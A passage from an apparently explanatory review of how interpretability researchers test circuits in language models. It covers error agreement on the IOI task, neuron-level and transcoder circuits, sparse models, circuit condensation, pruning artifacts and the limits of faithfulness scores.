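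On the IOI task, many of the prompts where the circuit did worst had a kiss or a necklace as the object given. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but respond to romantic ones. The dataset had only eight objects, so other objects might cause similar failures.

### Right answers and wrong answers

Researchers often leave out the prompts that a model gets wrong, for example by searching for an IOI circuit using only prompts the model answers correctly. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) kept the prompts the model got wrong and scored them separately. Their main measure is error agreement, the share of the model's errors on which the circuit gives the same wrong answer.

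For IOI, the model and the circuit each choose whichever of the two names has the higher logit. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 test prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested four circuits on all of these prompts and on 10,000 that GPT-2 small answered correctly. The faithfulness scores and the first two agreement columns in the table use mean ablation.

| Circuit | Size | Normalised faithfulness | Agreement on right answers | Error agreement | Error agreement, resample ablation |
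|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | about 260 edges | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% | 17.6% |

A circuit that chose between the two names at random would reproduce half of the model's errors. Under mean ablation, all four circuits reproduce fewer than half, because they usually choose the right name when the model doesn't. From these figures, we calculate that the published circuit is right on 99.4% of IOI prompts, slightly more than the model's 99.1%.

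The published circuit gives the same answer as the model on about 98.8% of all prompts, even though it fails to reproduce most of the model's errors. Those errors are so rare that other tests easily miss this failure. Geng and colleagues' earlier test found 99% agreement but used only 100 prompts, on which we'd expect the model to make about one error.

Resample ablation gives higher error agreement, but for most of these circuits it also lowers agreement on right answers. For the published circuit, agreement on right answers falls from 99.5% to 91.2%.

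Small margins alone don't seem to explain why the published circuit disagrees with the model on errors. The model's errors may tend to have small margins, and when the two names have nearly equal logits, a small disturbance can change which is higher. To control for this, Zhang and colleagues looked for a prompt to match each error, one that the model got right by the same margin to within 0.1 logits. They found matches for 805 of the 884 errors. The circuit agreed with the model on 94.9% of these right answers and on only 14.8% of the errors.

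Ablation mostly moves the IOI circuit towards the right name, as we'd expect if the circuit left out parts that normally favour the wrong name on these prompts. If ablation only added noise, it would reverse close right answers about as often as close wrong ones.

The control gave a different result on some other tasks. On difficult science questions in Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit with 2% of the edges matched 80.0% of the full model's right answers and 54.9% of its errors. Among right answers with margins similar to those of the errors, it matched only 46.7%. The circuit does badly on both right and wrong answers when the margin is small, so its low agreement on errors here doesn't suggest that errors have a separate cause.

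Some circuits match the model's errors about as well as its right answers. In the docstring task, where the model was wrong on 35% of prompts, a 500-edge EAP-IG circuit matched 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the right answers under mean ablation. With 14 possible answers, a circuit would rarely match an error by chance. The published docstring circuit, by contrast, matched 35.8% of the errors and 77.1% of the right answers.

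### Trying to recover the errors

The search methods for IOI had few errors to learn from, since the model got only 135 of the 13,000 search prompts wrong. But this can't be the only reason circuits match errors less well. On science questions, the model Gemma-2 2B got 38% of the search prompts wrong, yet a circuit with 1% of the edges matched 80.3% of the model's right answers and only 54.4% of its errors.

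Zhang and colleagues also repeated the ACDC search on IOI, giving errors half of the total weight. The circuit's agreement with the full model rose from 9.3% to 37.0% on errors but fell from 98.7% to 91.0% on right answers. On 100,000 prompts, the circuit would match about 245 more errors and about 7,600 fewer right answers. They got a similar result with a search set of 500 errors and 500 right answers.

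Adding parts to the published circuit worked much better. Zhang and colleagues searched 3,574 possible additions, each a single head at one position in the sentence. They used gradients to pick promising candidates, then tested these exactly. Their search rewarded additions that reproduced errors, and penalised extra nodes and any loss of more than half a percentage point on right answers.

The final circuit had 63 additional nodes, compared with 26 in the original. On 26,000 new prompts with 225 errors, error agreement rose from 14.2% to 75.1%. Agreement on right answers fell from 99.34% to 98.93%.

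The larger circuit matches 137 more of the model's errors but 106 fewer of its right answers, so its total agreement with the model rises by 31 prompts in 26,000, or about 0.1 percentage points. The 63 extra nodes would therefore barely change a score that counted all prompts together.

As a control, random additions of the same kind raised error agreement to between 17% and 41%, with a median of 29%, so about 15 of the 61 points gained may come simply from making the circuit larger. A second control added a constant to the logit of the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. When the constant was set so that the circuit lost about as many right answers as it did from adding the 63 nodes, error agreement reached only 20.4%. The extra nodes must therefore carry information about which prompts the model gets wrong.

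The additions also helped under resample ablation, raising agreement on errors from 40.9% to 60.9% and agreement on right answers from 91.4% to 97.7%. However, on another 5,200 new prompts with mean ablation, agreement on right answers fell by 0.85 percentage points, more than the 0.5 points the search was supposed to allow.

### How a bone changes the answer

One of GPT-2 small's errors is on the prompt "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The published circuit gives the right answer, "Sara", but the full model scores "Courtney" higher.

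In the published circuit, a group of inhibition heads responds to the repeated name, "Courtney", and normally steers the name movers away from copying it. The circuit leaves out heads that carry information about the object, here the bone. When Zhang and colleagues restore these heads, the inhibition heads process the repeated name differently and send a different signal. The name movers then attend more to "Courtney" and copy it.

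To test this account, the researchers ran the published circuit on the 137 prompts whose errors the larger circuit newly reproduced. They replaced only the signal that the inhibition heads send to the name movers with its value from the larger circuit. The published circuit then produced the wrong name on 120 of these prompts.

They also tested the role of the object. They left the prompt unchanged but replaced the information that the added heads take from the object's position with the corresponding information from a prompt about a snack. The larger circuit then gave the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated this with the inhibition heads' outputs held fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. Much of the object's effect therefore passes through the inhibition heads, but some takes other routes.

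The circuit also omits a computation in which five first-layer heads change how the model represents the right name. This change makes the name movers less likely to retrieve that name and the negative heads more likely to do so. Restoring this change alone reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

These experiments don't show which property of a bone leads to the wrong name. They fit with the failures on kisses and necklaces, since in both cases the object affects the answer through parts of the model that the published circuit leaves out. That circuit describes how GPT-2 small uses the names and their order, and its discoverers tested it on averages over many objects.

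Zhang and colleagues studied only this one circuit in such detail, and the same mechanisms may not explain errors in other tasks. They note that error agreement is necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation, because a circuit could reach the same wrong answer differently from the model. The measure also can't help with every shortfall. They left out the greater-than task because GPT-2 small's most likely answer is always valid, so a circuit has no errors to reproduce.

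## Finer units and sparser models

Most of the circuits discussed so far consist of whole attention heads and MLP layers in models trained only to predict text. Some researchers have built circuits from much smaller units, such as single neurons. Others have trained models so that a small circuit can do the task. Both approaches have produced small circuits that match or nearly match the full model on simple tasks, though some of these circuits work differently from it.

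### Neurons instead of whole layers

Each neuron in an MLP layer computes one number, called its activation, from the residual stream. It then multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the stream. The layer's output is the sum of what its neurons add. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons.

A circuit made of whole layers has to include all of a layer's neurons or none. If only 50 neurons in a layer help with the task, the circuit must either omit them or include the other 3,022 as well. The four MLP layers in the greater-than circuit have 18.9 million parameters. If the task needed only 100 neurons in each layer, those neurons would have about 0.6 million.

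In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built circuits from single neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. The task was subject–verb agreement. For example, the model should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". They used 300 pairs of sentences to find each circuit and 40 other pairs to test it under mean ablation. They counted the same neuron at different token positions as different nodes.

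About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all of the model's ability to do the task. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons at each token position, so the circuit contains less than 0.05% of them even if we count only one position.

The result depended on using neuron activations as the units. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of each MLP layer's output vector, and circuits built from those coordinates needed about 100 times as many nodes. One neuron usually adds something to almost every coordinate, so keeping its contribution means keeping almost the whole vector. Arora and colleagues think activations work better because the layer applies its nonlinear function to each one separately.

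A better scoring method, RelP, also helped. It multiplies the difference between a neuron's clean and corrupted activations by a gradient, as EAP does for edges, but calculates the gradient as if the attention patterns and some other nonlinear parts of the model were constant. RelP found better circuits than integrated gradients in almost every comparison.

Arora and colleagues ablated only MLP neurons and left the attention heads running, which made their test easier than a test of a complete circuit. They found the connections between neurons much harder to narrow down than the neurons themselves. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness just above 80%. As in Bayat Makou and colleagues' experiments, keeping every connection between the chosen nodes can make a circuit look more complete than it is.

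### Learned features and their errors

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a circuit of neurons can be hard to interpret even if it performs well. Researchers can instead train a second network to represent the model's computation using features that ideally each respond to one thing.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did this in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) with a cross-layer transcoder. This network learns to predict the outputs of the model's MLP layers from their inputs, using only a few active features at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one.

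Researchers replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with 10 million learned features. The resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which excluded very easy predictions. Every feature was available, so the shortfall can't come from a circuit that is too small. The features only approximate the MLP layers, and their errors build up from one layer to the next.

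To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add error nodes that make up the difference between each MLP layer's output and what the features predict. If a layer adds 10 to some direction in the residual stream and the features predict 8, an error node supplies the other 2. They also fix the attention patterns and the divisors used in normalisation at their values from the original run. The resulting model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but only because of these corrections.

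In an attribution graph drawn from this model, each edge shows how much one node contributes to another. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph doesn't explain how the model computes their values. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt's tokens and the other 39% to error nodes. The graph also doesn't explain why the model attends to one word and not another, because the attention patterns are fixed.

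The full graphs are too large to read, so the researchers prune them, but the smaller graphs explain less. For a prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes accounted for 87% of the input to nodes, weighted by each node's importance. A graph with 55 nodes accounted for 70%, and one with 27 nodes for 58%. Inputs from pruned nodes count as unexplained in this measure, as do inputs from error nodes.

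An exact match on the original prompt does not guarantee that the graph predicts the effects of changing features. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the corrected model and made the same changes in the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew considerably over later layers, especially in the size of the effects. The researchers suspect that holding the normalisation divisors constant is partly responsible.

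Features can also divide a task differently from neurons. The interpretability company Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small and traced the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Hanna and colleagues had found neurons that promote years after the start year, whatever that year is. But in Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, one of the most influential features promotes large numbers, particularly those above 60, largely regardless of the start year. Another is active only for start years from 06 to 14 and promotes end years from about 10 to 30.

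A circuit of features found on this prompt would probably do badly on a prompt with the start year 1760, because the second feature would be inactive. Covering all start years might take many similar features, one for each range of years. Smaller units can therefore make a circuit larger when the prompts vary, even if each prompt needs only a few units.

### Models with few weights

Another approach is to train the model itself to have fewer connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a paper from OpenAI, describes transformers trained this way on Python code. After every training step, the training procedure sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is not zero.

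In these circuits, a node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a place where a component reads or writes one coordinate of the residual stream. An edge is a single nonzero weight. The edge counts therefore can't be compared with those for GPT-2 small, where one edge carries a whole vector.

The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations. For each task, they learned a mask over the nodes that kept both the prediction loss and the number of nodes low, and they mean-ablated everything outside the circuit. They usually targeted a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

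They then compared a sparse model with a dense one, in which nearly all weights are nonzero. The two models predicted code in general about equally well, but at any given loss on the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. In both models, larger circuits could reach a lower loss.

This supports the explanation based on size, as long as size is measured relative to how widely the model spreads the task. A circuit that is large enough in the sparse model may be far too small in the dense one, even though the two models are about equally capable. Circuits in Elimadi's adversarially trained models also needed fewer edges for high faithfulness, though training did not push the models' weights towards sparsity.

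One circuit closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, using 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early MLP layer has one neuron that detects any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

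The researchers used another circuit to predict mistakes by the full model. This circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. If the circuit describes the model correctly, a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with a single bracket. The unpruned model did make this mistake. This is better evidence for the circuit than a low loss on the prompts used for pruning, because those prompts did not include such long lists.

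After pruning, the researchers fitted a scale and an offset to each circuit's final logits because the pruned models' probabilities were often poorly calibrated. This adjustment makes the circuits' losses harder to interpret. For example, if a circuit has a logit difference of 2 where the full model has 4, multiplying by 2 removes the shortfall without adding any missing part. The researchers write that it is unclear whether the adjustment is justified in general.

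Sparse models also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. To connect them to ordinary models, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with linear maps that translate between their internal vectors. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model's probability of the other mark rose sharply. A second experiment of this kind had a weaker effect.

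A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models.

### Models with few active neurons

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) leaves the weights dense but limits the number of active neurons. Its five-layer model, trained on simple children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer. At each token, the model keeps only the eight largest activations in each of these layers and sets the rest to zero.

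After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the full model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. The researchers ranked neurons by their effect on this probability and searched for a small set that preserved it with all other MLP neurons set to zero. Eleven neurons kept 95% of the probability. Some respond to words such as "for" and "something", some to the character's hunger, and others promote verbs, including "eat".

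When the researchers instead ablated these 11 neurons in the full model, 20% of the original probability remained, so the rest of the model could still do a little of the task. They repeated the search on 15 more prompts. On 14 of them, a circuit of at most 50 neurons kept 95% of the probability, and the median size was 12.

These circuits are smaller than the 200-neuron circuits in Llama, but each one covers a single prompt rather than a whole task. As in the Llama experiments, the attention heads kept running.

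Zero ablation should also do less damage here than in an ordinary model. At any token, 8,184 of the 8,192 neurons in a layer are already zero, so later layers were trained on inputs that are mostly zeros. The model's good results may therefore come partly from having fewer relevant neurons and partly from zero being a more suitable replacement value.

The sparsity requires a much wider model. Korznikov and colleagues also trained dense models, and one predicted text about as well with an eighth as many MLP neurons. When they trained a dense MLP layer to imitate a sparse one, each dense neuron mixed the roles of about 150 sparse neurons. This may explain why a circuit of ordinary neurons can include so much unrelated computation.

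### Training the circuit to be sufficient

An existing model can also be trained to use fewer edges for one task. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) alternates between removing edges and training the model to work without them.

The method looks for the smallest circuit that meets two conditions:

- accuracy on the task ≥ the full model's accuracy − 0.05
- perplexity on other text ≤ 1.05 × the original model's perplexity

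Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so the second condition limits the damage to the model's general abilities. Each round starts by ranking the remaining edges with a version of EAP-IG and removing the lowest-ranked 30%. Removed edges carry values from a corrupted prompt.

The method then trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while the original weights stay fixed. Training minimises the KL divergence between the original model's output and the circuit's, so the adapter learns to imitate the original model, including its mistakes, instead of learning the right answers. If the result violates either condition, the method restores the previous state and tries a smaller cut.

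Senthil Kumar tested four tasks in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters, using three random seeds for each combination of task and model. The 96 resulting circuits had between 3 and 1,976 edges. In 30 of the 32 combinations, they were smaller than the circuits EAP-IG found in the unmodified models, by a factor of 8.1 on average.

The gap was widest for the smallest circuits. In 19 of the 96 runs, the condensed circuit had at most 13 edges. For those 19 runs, the circuits from unmodified models that matched the condensed circuits in accuracy had at least 68 edges, with a median of 416.

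| Task | Average reduction in edges | Accuracy, nothing ablated | Accuracy without the circuit | Accuracy without as many random edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 17.7 times | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Induction | 18.2 times | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 5.1 times | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Docstring | 2.7 times | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

On new test prompts, 91 of the 96 small circuits stayed within the permitted accuracy loss of five percentage points, and the other five exceeded it by a median of 0.9 points. But the adapted models got somewhat worse at other text, with perplexity rising by a median of 9% on a collection of Wikipedia articles that the method had not used.

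The improvement came from training the adapter, not from a better search. When Senthil Kumar ran the same procedure without training the adapter, the circuits were 7.4 times larger on average. These larger circuits contained nearly all of the condensed circuits' edges. In the original model, those edges seem to form a core that depends on many others, and training seems to have removed much of that dependence.

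Training could have done this by moving useful computation into the core or by making the core ignore misleading values from corrupted prompts. As a control, Senthil Kumar condensed IOI and then searched the adapted models for circuits for all four tasks. The IOI circuits were a median of 16 times smaller than before, while the circuits for the other tasks had not shrunk. This counts against a general resistance to misleading values, but the model could still have learned to resist only those from the corrupted prompts used for IOI.

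The edge counts also make the circuits look simpler than they are. The graph gives each attention layer one shared input, so GPT-2 small has 2,041 edges instead of 32,491. Each MLP layer is a single node, so a circuit with three edges can include a whole MLP layer with thousands of neurons. The adapter doesn't count towards the circuit's size either.

Based on its outputs, a condensed circuit still seems to describe the original model to a large extent, even though the weights have changed. The circuits gave the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test prompts. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the KL divergence from the original was 0.056, compared with 0.50 for a matched circuit from the unmodified model.

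The condensed circuits also predicted the original model's errors fairly well. Given one prompt that the model got wrong and one that it got right, they identified the one it got wrong a median of 89% of the time, compared with 65% for circuits with the same number of edges from unmodified models. Only 11 combinations allowed this comparison, all on agreement or induction.

The mechanisms match less completely. The condensed IOI circuit in GPT-2 small has 24 heads, 17 of which are among the 26 that Wang and colleagues identified. It keeps all three name movers but drops three of the eight backup name movers. Senthil Kumar therefore describes it as a sufficient part of the published mechanism, not a reconstruction.

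### Circuits that pruning creates

A researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated OpenAI's work on sparse models using three tasks in ordinary English. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits than dense ones, and the circuits looked interpretable, but some did not work like the model they came from.

Pruning can find a circuit for a rule the model had no reason to have learned, as a nonsense task showed most clearly. In the original task, the model completes a short sentence with "he" or "she" to match a name. In the nonsense version, the correct answer is "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed the nonsense rule more than 95% of the time. The original task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

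Pruning can produce a circuit that the full model never used, because switching off nodes changes what the remaining nodes compute. With thousands of nodes to choose from, an optimiser can find a combination that produces almost any simple behaviour. A small gap between the circuit's performance and the full model's then reflects how well the search did, and not necessarily how the model produces the behaviour.

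Individual nodes also behaved differently in the circuits than in the full model. In one circuit for a simplified IOI task, a node's value at the last token depended on the gender of the first name, and the node lowered the logit of "him" accordingly. In the full model, its value at that token did not depend on the first name. In a pronoun circuit, an attention head attended evenly to the whole sentence, but in the full model it attended strongly to the name.

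Some circuits followed a different rule. The simplified IOI prompts were sentences like "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right answer is "him". The two names in the search prompts always had different genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's.

These rules disagree when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of such prompts, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starts, 77 met the target loss on the prompts used for the search. Many of the resulting circuits did as well as the full model on those prompts, or nearly so, but gave the right answer almost no probability on slightly different prompts where the genders matched.

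These experiments are evidence against the pruning method, but not against training models with sparse weights. They also used zero ablation, whereas the OpenAI researchers used mean ablation. Mean ablation produced pronoun circuits of around 100 nodes and may have made them more faithful. The successful prediction about long lists suggests that at least some of the OpenAI circuits describe what the full model does.

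Circuit Condensation has even more freedom, because it changes the weights as well as choosing the edges. As a control, Senthil Kumar trained adapters for random circuits of the same size as the condensed ones. None matched the condensed circuits' accuracy, and the median accuracy of random circuits with 16 edges or fewer was 0.001. An adapter evidently can't make just any small set of edges sufficient, though it might still make a carefully chosen set work differently from the original model.

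### How normalisation magnifies a weak signal

A pruned circuit can also gain from layer normalisation, through the same rescaling that partly explains self-repair. Zero ablation removes most of what normally goes into the residual stream, so the stream has a smaller norm. Layer normalisation then divides it by a smaller number, which makes the remaining components' contributions larger.

Suppose the full model's residual stream has a length of 30, with 3 units pointing towards the right answer. Normalisation divides those 3 units by the length, giving 0.10. A circuit might supply only 1 of the 3 units, but if its stream has a length of 5, its normalised signal is 0.20, twice as strong as the full model's.

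To prevent this, the replication recorded the divisors from the full model and used them when running the circuit. In the example, the circuit's signal would be 1/30, or about 0.03. With the divisors fixed, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss, so normalisation had evidently been hiding a shortfall in the smaller ones.

Fixing the divisors only partly solved the problem. On prompts where both names had the same gender, the new circuits did better in the larger of two sparse models but worse in the smaller one.

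Resample ablation should be less prone to this effect, because values from another prompt keep the residual stream at roughly its usual length. Zero ablation can distort results in both directions. It can badly damage a circuit found under other conditions, as it did in the larger Pythia models, but a search that uses it throughout can find circuits that benefit from it.

### Ablating random or hostile subsets

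Researchers who break models' weights down into simple parts have seen similar problems when pruning their own graphs. If a method always ablates everything outside the circuit, it can leave out important nodes whose effects happen to cancel. The researchers suggest ablating only some of the outside nodes at a time, in many combinations.

In such a test, every node in the circuit runs normally. A node outside it passes on

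r × *z* + (1 − r) × *a*

where *z* is its ordinary output, *a* is its ablated value, and r is either 0 or 1. The usual test sets r to 0 for every outside node. A stochastic test chooses each r at random and repeats the run many times. If the outside nodes really don't matter, the output should stay close to the full model's every time.

Suppose again that a circuit contributes 3 to the task score and omits one node that adds 4 and another that subtracts 4. Ablating both nodes, as the usual test does, leaves the score at 3, so there is no shortfall. But the score rises to 7 if we ablate only the node that subtracts, and falls to −1 if we ablate only the one that adds. If we ablate each node independently with probability one half, one of these two errors appears in half the runs.

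The stochastic test also makes it harder to exploit normalisation. When many nodes outside the circuit are still running, the residual stream stays closer to its usual length, so the circuit can't depend on an unusually small divisor.

With hundreds of outside nodes, random choices may miss the most damaging combination. An adversarial test searches for it by choosing the values of r that move the output furthest from the full model's. Without limits, the search could make even a good circuit fail by exploiting small random effects on each prompt. One solution is to use the same combination for a whole batch of prompts.

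Neither test would reveal every missing part. In Niels and Iván's toy model, the backup node B2 stays inactive as long as B1 is active. A circuit of A and B1 gives the right output whether B2 is on or off, so it passes even though it lacks B2. To find B2, we would also have to ablate parts of the circuit itself.

The adversarial test would probably require larger circuits. The usual test ablates every outside node at once, and the adversarial test includes that combination among others. For the same permitted error, the smallest circuit that passes the adversarial test must therefore be at least as large as the smallest that passes the usual one.

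## What a faithfulness score can support

A faithfulness score is good evidence for some claims about a circuit and poor evidence for others. The table lists five claims that researchers make, roughly from weakest to strongest, with a test for each.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The circuit does better than chance | Compare it with random circuits of the same size |
| The circuit can do the task alone | Ablate everything else and measure the task score on new prompts |
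| The model needs the circuit | Ablate the circuit and leave everything else running |
| The circuit reproduces the model's outputs input by input | Compare the outputs on each prompt, including prompts the model gets wrong |
| The circuit works the way the model works | Use the circuit to predict what happens when we change values inside the full model, then check |

An ordinary faithfulness score only tests whether the circuit can do the task alone.

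### How each claim can still be false

A circuit can beat random circuits without reflecting anything the model has learned. A search compares thousands of edges and keeps the best, so the circuit it finds might beat a random one even in an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found apparent brain responses because it did not correct for the number of comparisons. The 2025 paper recommends running the same method on networks with random weights. If the trained network's result beats the results from all 20 of 20 random networks, the p-value is 1/21, just under 5%.

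A circuit that does a task on its own may use a method the full model never uses, as the circuit for the nonsense pronoun task did.

Tests of whether the model needs a circuit can understate the need, because self-repair can hide it, or overstate it, because ablation can do damage that has little to do with the task. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gives an example in which Qwen3-0.6B chose which of two cities was a country's capital. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the logit difference between the two cities by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because those values hardly vary between questions. The model relies on a constant from these neurons, and Yavuz found no sign that they carry information about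 the particular country.

Even when a group of neurons affects the content of an answer, the model may not depend on that group. In a second experiment, Yavuz used two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Copying the values of 12 neurons from a question about the first step often made the model answer "Simba". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group in three models. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the model's preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it.

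Matching the model on one input is weak evidence that a circuit will match it on others. Wu and colleagues point out that a poor circuit can match the model on a single prompt by coincidence. Adding the right edges might make the match worse on that prompt but better on most others. Testing on many prompts reduces this problem but can still miss rare inputs.

Researchers use interchange interventions to test whether a circuit works the way the model does. Suppose someone claims that a particular head carries the start year in the greater-than task. We run the model on a prompt about a war that began in 1732, but give the head its value from a run on 1755. If the claim is right, the model should now favour years after 55.

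Several rival explanations can pass this test too. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments on small networks in which several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error and several algorithms passed the interchange tests perfectly. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that a single circuit has more than one faithful description, because we can describe it in more or less detail. That is less of a problem, since these descriptions can all be true at once.

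### Why 90% of the performance is not 90% of the mechanism

The share of the full model's performance that a circuit recovers depends on the baseline, the task score and the type of ablation, so recovering 90% doesn't necessarily mean that we understand 90% of the mechanism. The published IOI circuit's score went from 87% to nearly 150% when Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead of nodes.

Even in a fixed test, performance does not measure how much of the mechanism we have found. Consider three invented models that each use ten heads for a task, and a circuit that contains nine of them:

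| How the ten heads work | Performance with nine |
|---|---|
| Each adds an equal share of the answer | 90% |
| Each needs the output of the one before | 0% |
| The missing head is a backup that acts only when another fails | 100% |

Finding the parts of a circuit doesn't require understanding what they do. The full model has a faithfulness of 1 by definition, and a circuit that includes several whole MLP layers can score nearly as well even if nobody knows what most of the neurons in those layers do.

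The part a circuit leaves out may also matter most on rare inputs. Suppose a model handles 98% of prompts with one mechanism and 2% with another, and a circuit contains only the first. If the circuit matches the model on the 98% and scores zero on the rest, it recovers about 98% of the model's performance despite missing the second mechanism.

### Scores that favour the worse circuit

Researchers also use faithfulness to choose between circuits. Geng and colleagues tested how often this leads to the wrong choice. They scored circuits by KL divergence on 100 prompts, then measured how often each circuit gave the full model's answer on 100 new prompts. The second measurement always used resample ablation, with three sets of replacement values per prompt. For greater-than, they counted any valid year as correct. They compared circuits of the same size in pairs, and called a pair misranked if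 the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts.

They ran four search methods 30 times each on the IOI, greater-than, docstring and acronym-completion tasks. One method, Edge-SP, learns a mask over the edges. The table gives the share of misranked pairs for each type of ablation used in the faithfulness score. The figures in brackets are the average number of percentage points lost on the new prompts by choosing the wrong circuit.

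| Search method | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

An uninformative score would misrank about half of the pairs that differ, so faithfulness under resample ablation is clearly better than chance. Its mistakes are also mostly small. A loss of one or two points is three to six answers out of 300, and some of these rankings might reverse with other prompts. Mean and zero ablation do worse, but the test on new prompts uses resample ablation, which puts them at a disadvantage.

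Changing the scoring formula hardly helps. Across all four methods, resample ablation misranked 18.0% of pairs with KL divergence, 16.4% with logit difference and 17.6% with probability difference.

The search methods cause only part of the problem. Geng and colleagues also replaced some parts of the published circuits with random ones and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. Under resample ablation, faithfulness misranked 4–8% of pairs, depending on the task. Switching to zero ablation raised the rate by an average of 26 points across tasks. For greater-than, it rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, which is about chance.

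Geng and colleagues repeated the tests on ten tasks from InterpBench, a set of small transformers with known circuits. The known circuits gave the model's answer on 97–100% of new prompts. When they compared each known circuit with ones that the search methods found, faithfulness misranked 0.3–10.8% of pairs under resample ablation, depending on the method, and 40–48% under zero ablation.

Agreement with the model can't distinguish the known circuit from other circuits. On all ten tasks, the circuits that EAP-IG found matched the model's answers at least as often, on average, as the known circuit did. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's outputs without recovering its mechanism, so their results concern only behaviour.

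Replacement values seem to cause many of the misrankings. Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs and restored the normal values on some of the omitted edges, without changing the circuits. In 96 pairs, they found a set of edges that corrected the ranking on new prompts too. In 60 pairs, they only needed to restore the omitted inputs of about 5% of the nodes, often just one. However, the restored values may contain information the circuit could not have computed itself, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of misleading inputs from that of missing parts.

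### Many circuits for one task

The two IOI circuits that share only 96 edges come from *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, in which Chen and colleagues argue that a task usually has many circuits and that none of them is "the" circuit. Their search learns a mask over the edges by minimising

L(task) + a × L(size) + b × L(rest) + c × L(overlap)

The first two terms penalise wrong answers and large circuits. L(rest) penalises circuits whose omitted edges can do the task without them, and L(overlap) penalises edges that an earlier circuit uses. The weights a, b and c control how much each penalty counts.

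In 20 runs on IOI, the circuits had 929 edges on average and chose the right name 99.6% of the time under zero ablation. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits, while 7,382 appeared in at least one. Another 20 runs without the overlap penalty shared only 20 edges, so the penalty was not the main reason for the low overlap. For docstring and several grammar tasks, Chen and colleagues found pairs of accurate circuits that overlapped by 5–11%.

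These circuits have more in common than their edge counts suggest. They share a much larger proportion of their nodes than of their edges. Chen and colleagues also intersected many circuits, and the resulting 11-edge circuit still chose the right name more than 90% of the time.

They reduced this core to three edges, which gave the right name on 86.7% of prompts. The edges run from the token vectors to the first MLP layer, from there to the value input of a head in the eleventh layer, and from that head to the logits. The head is one of the negative heads that Wang and colleagues identified.

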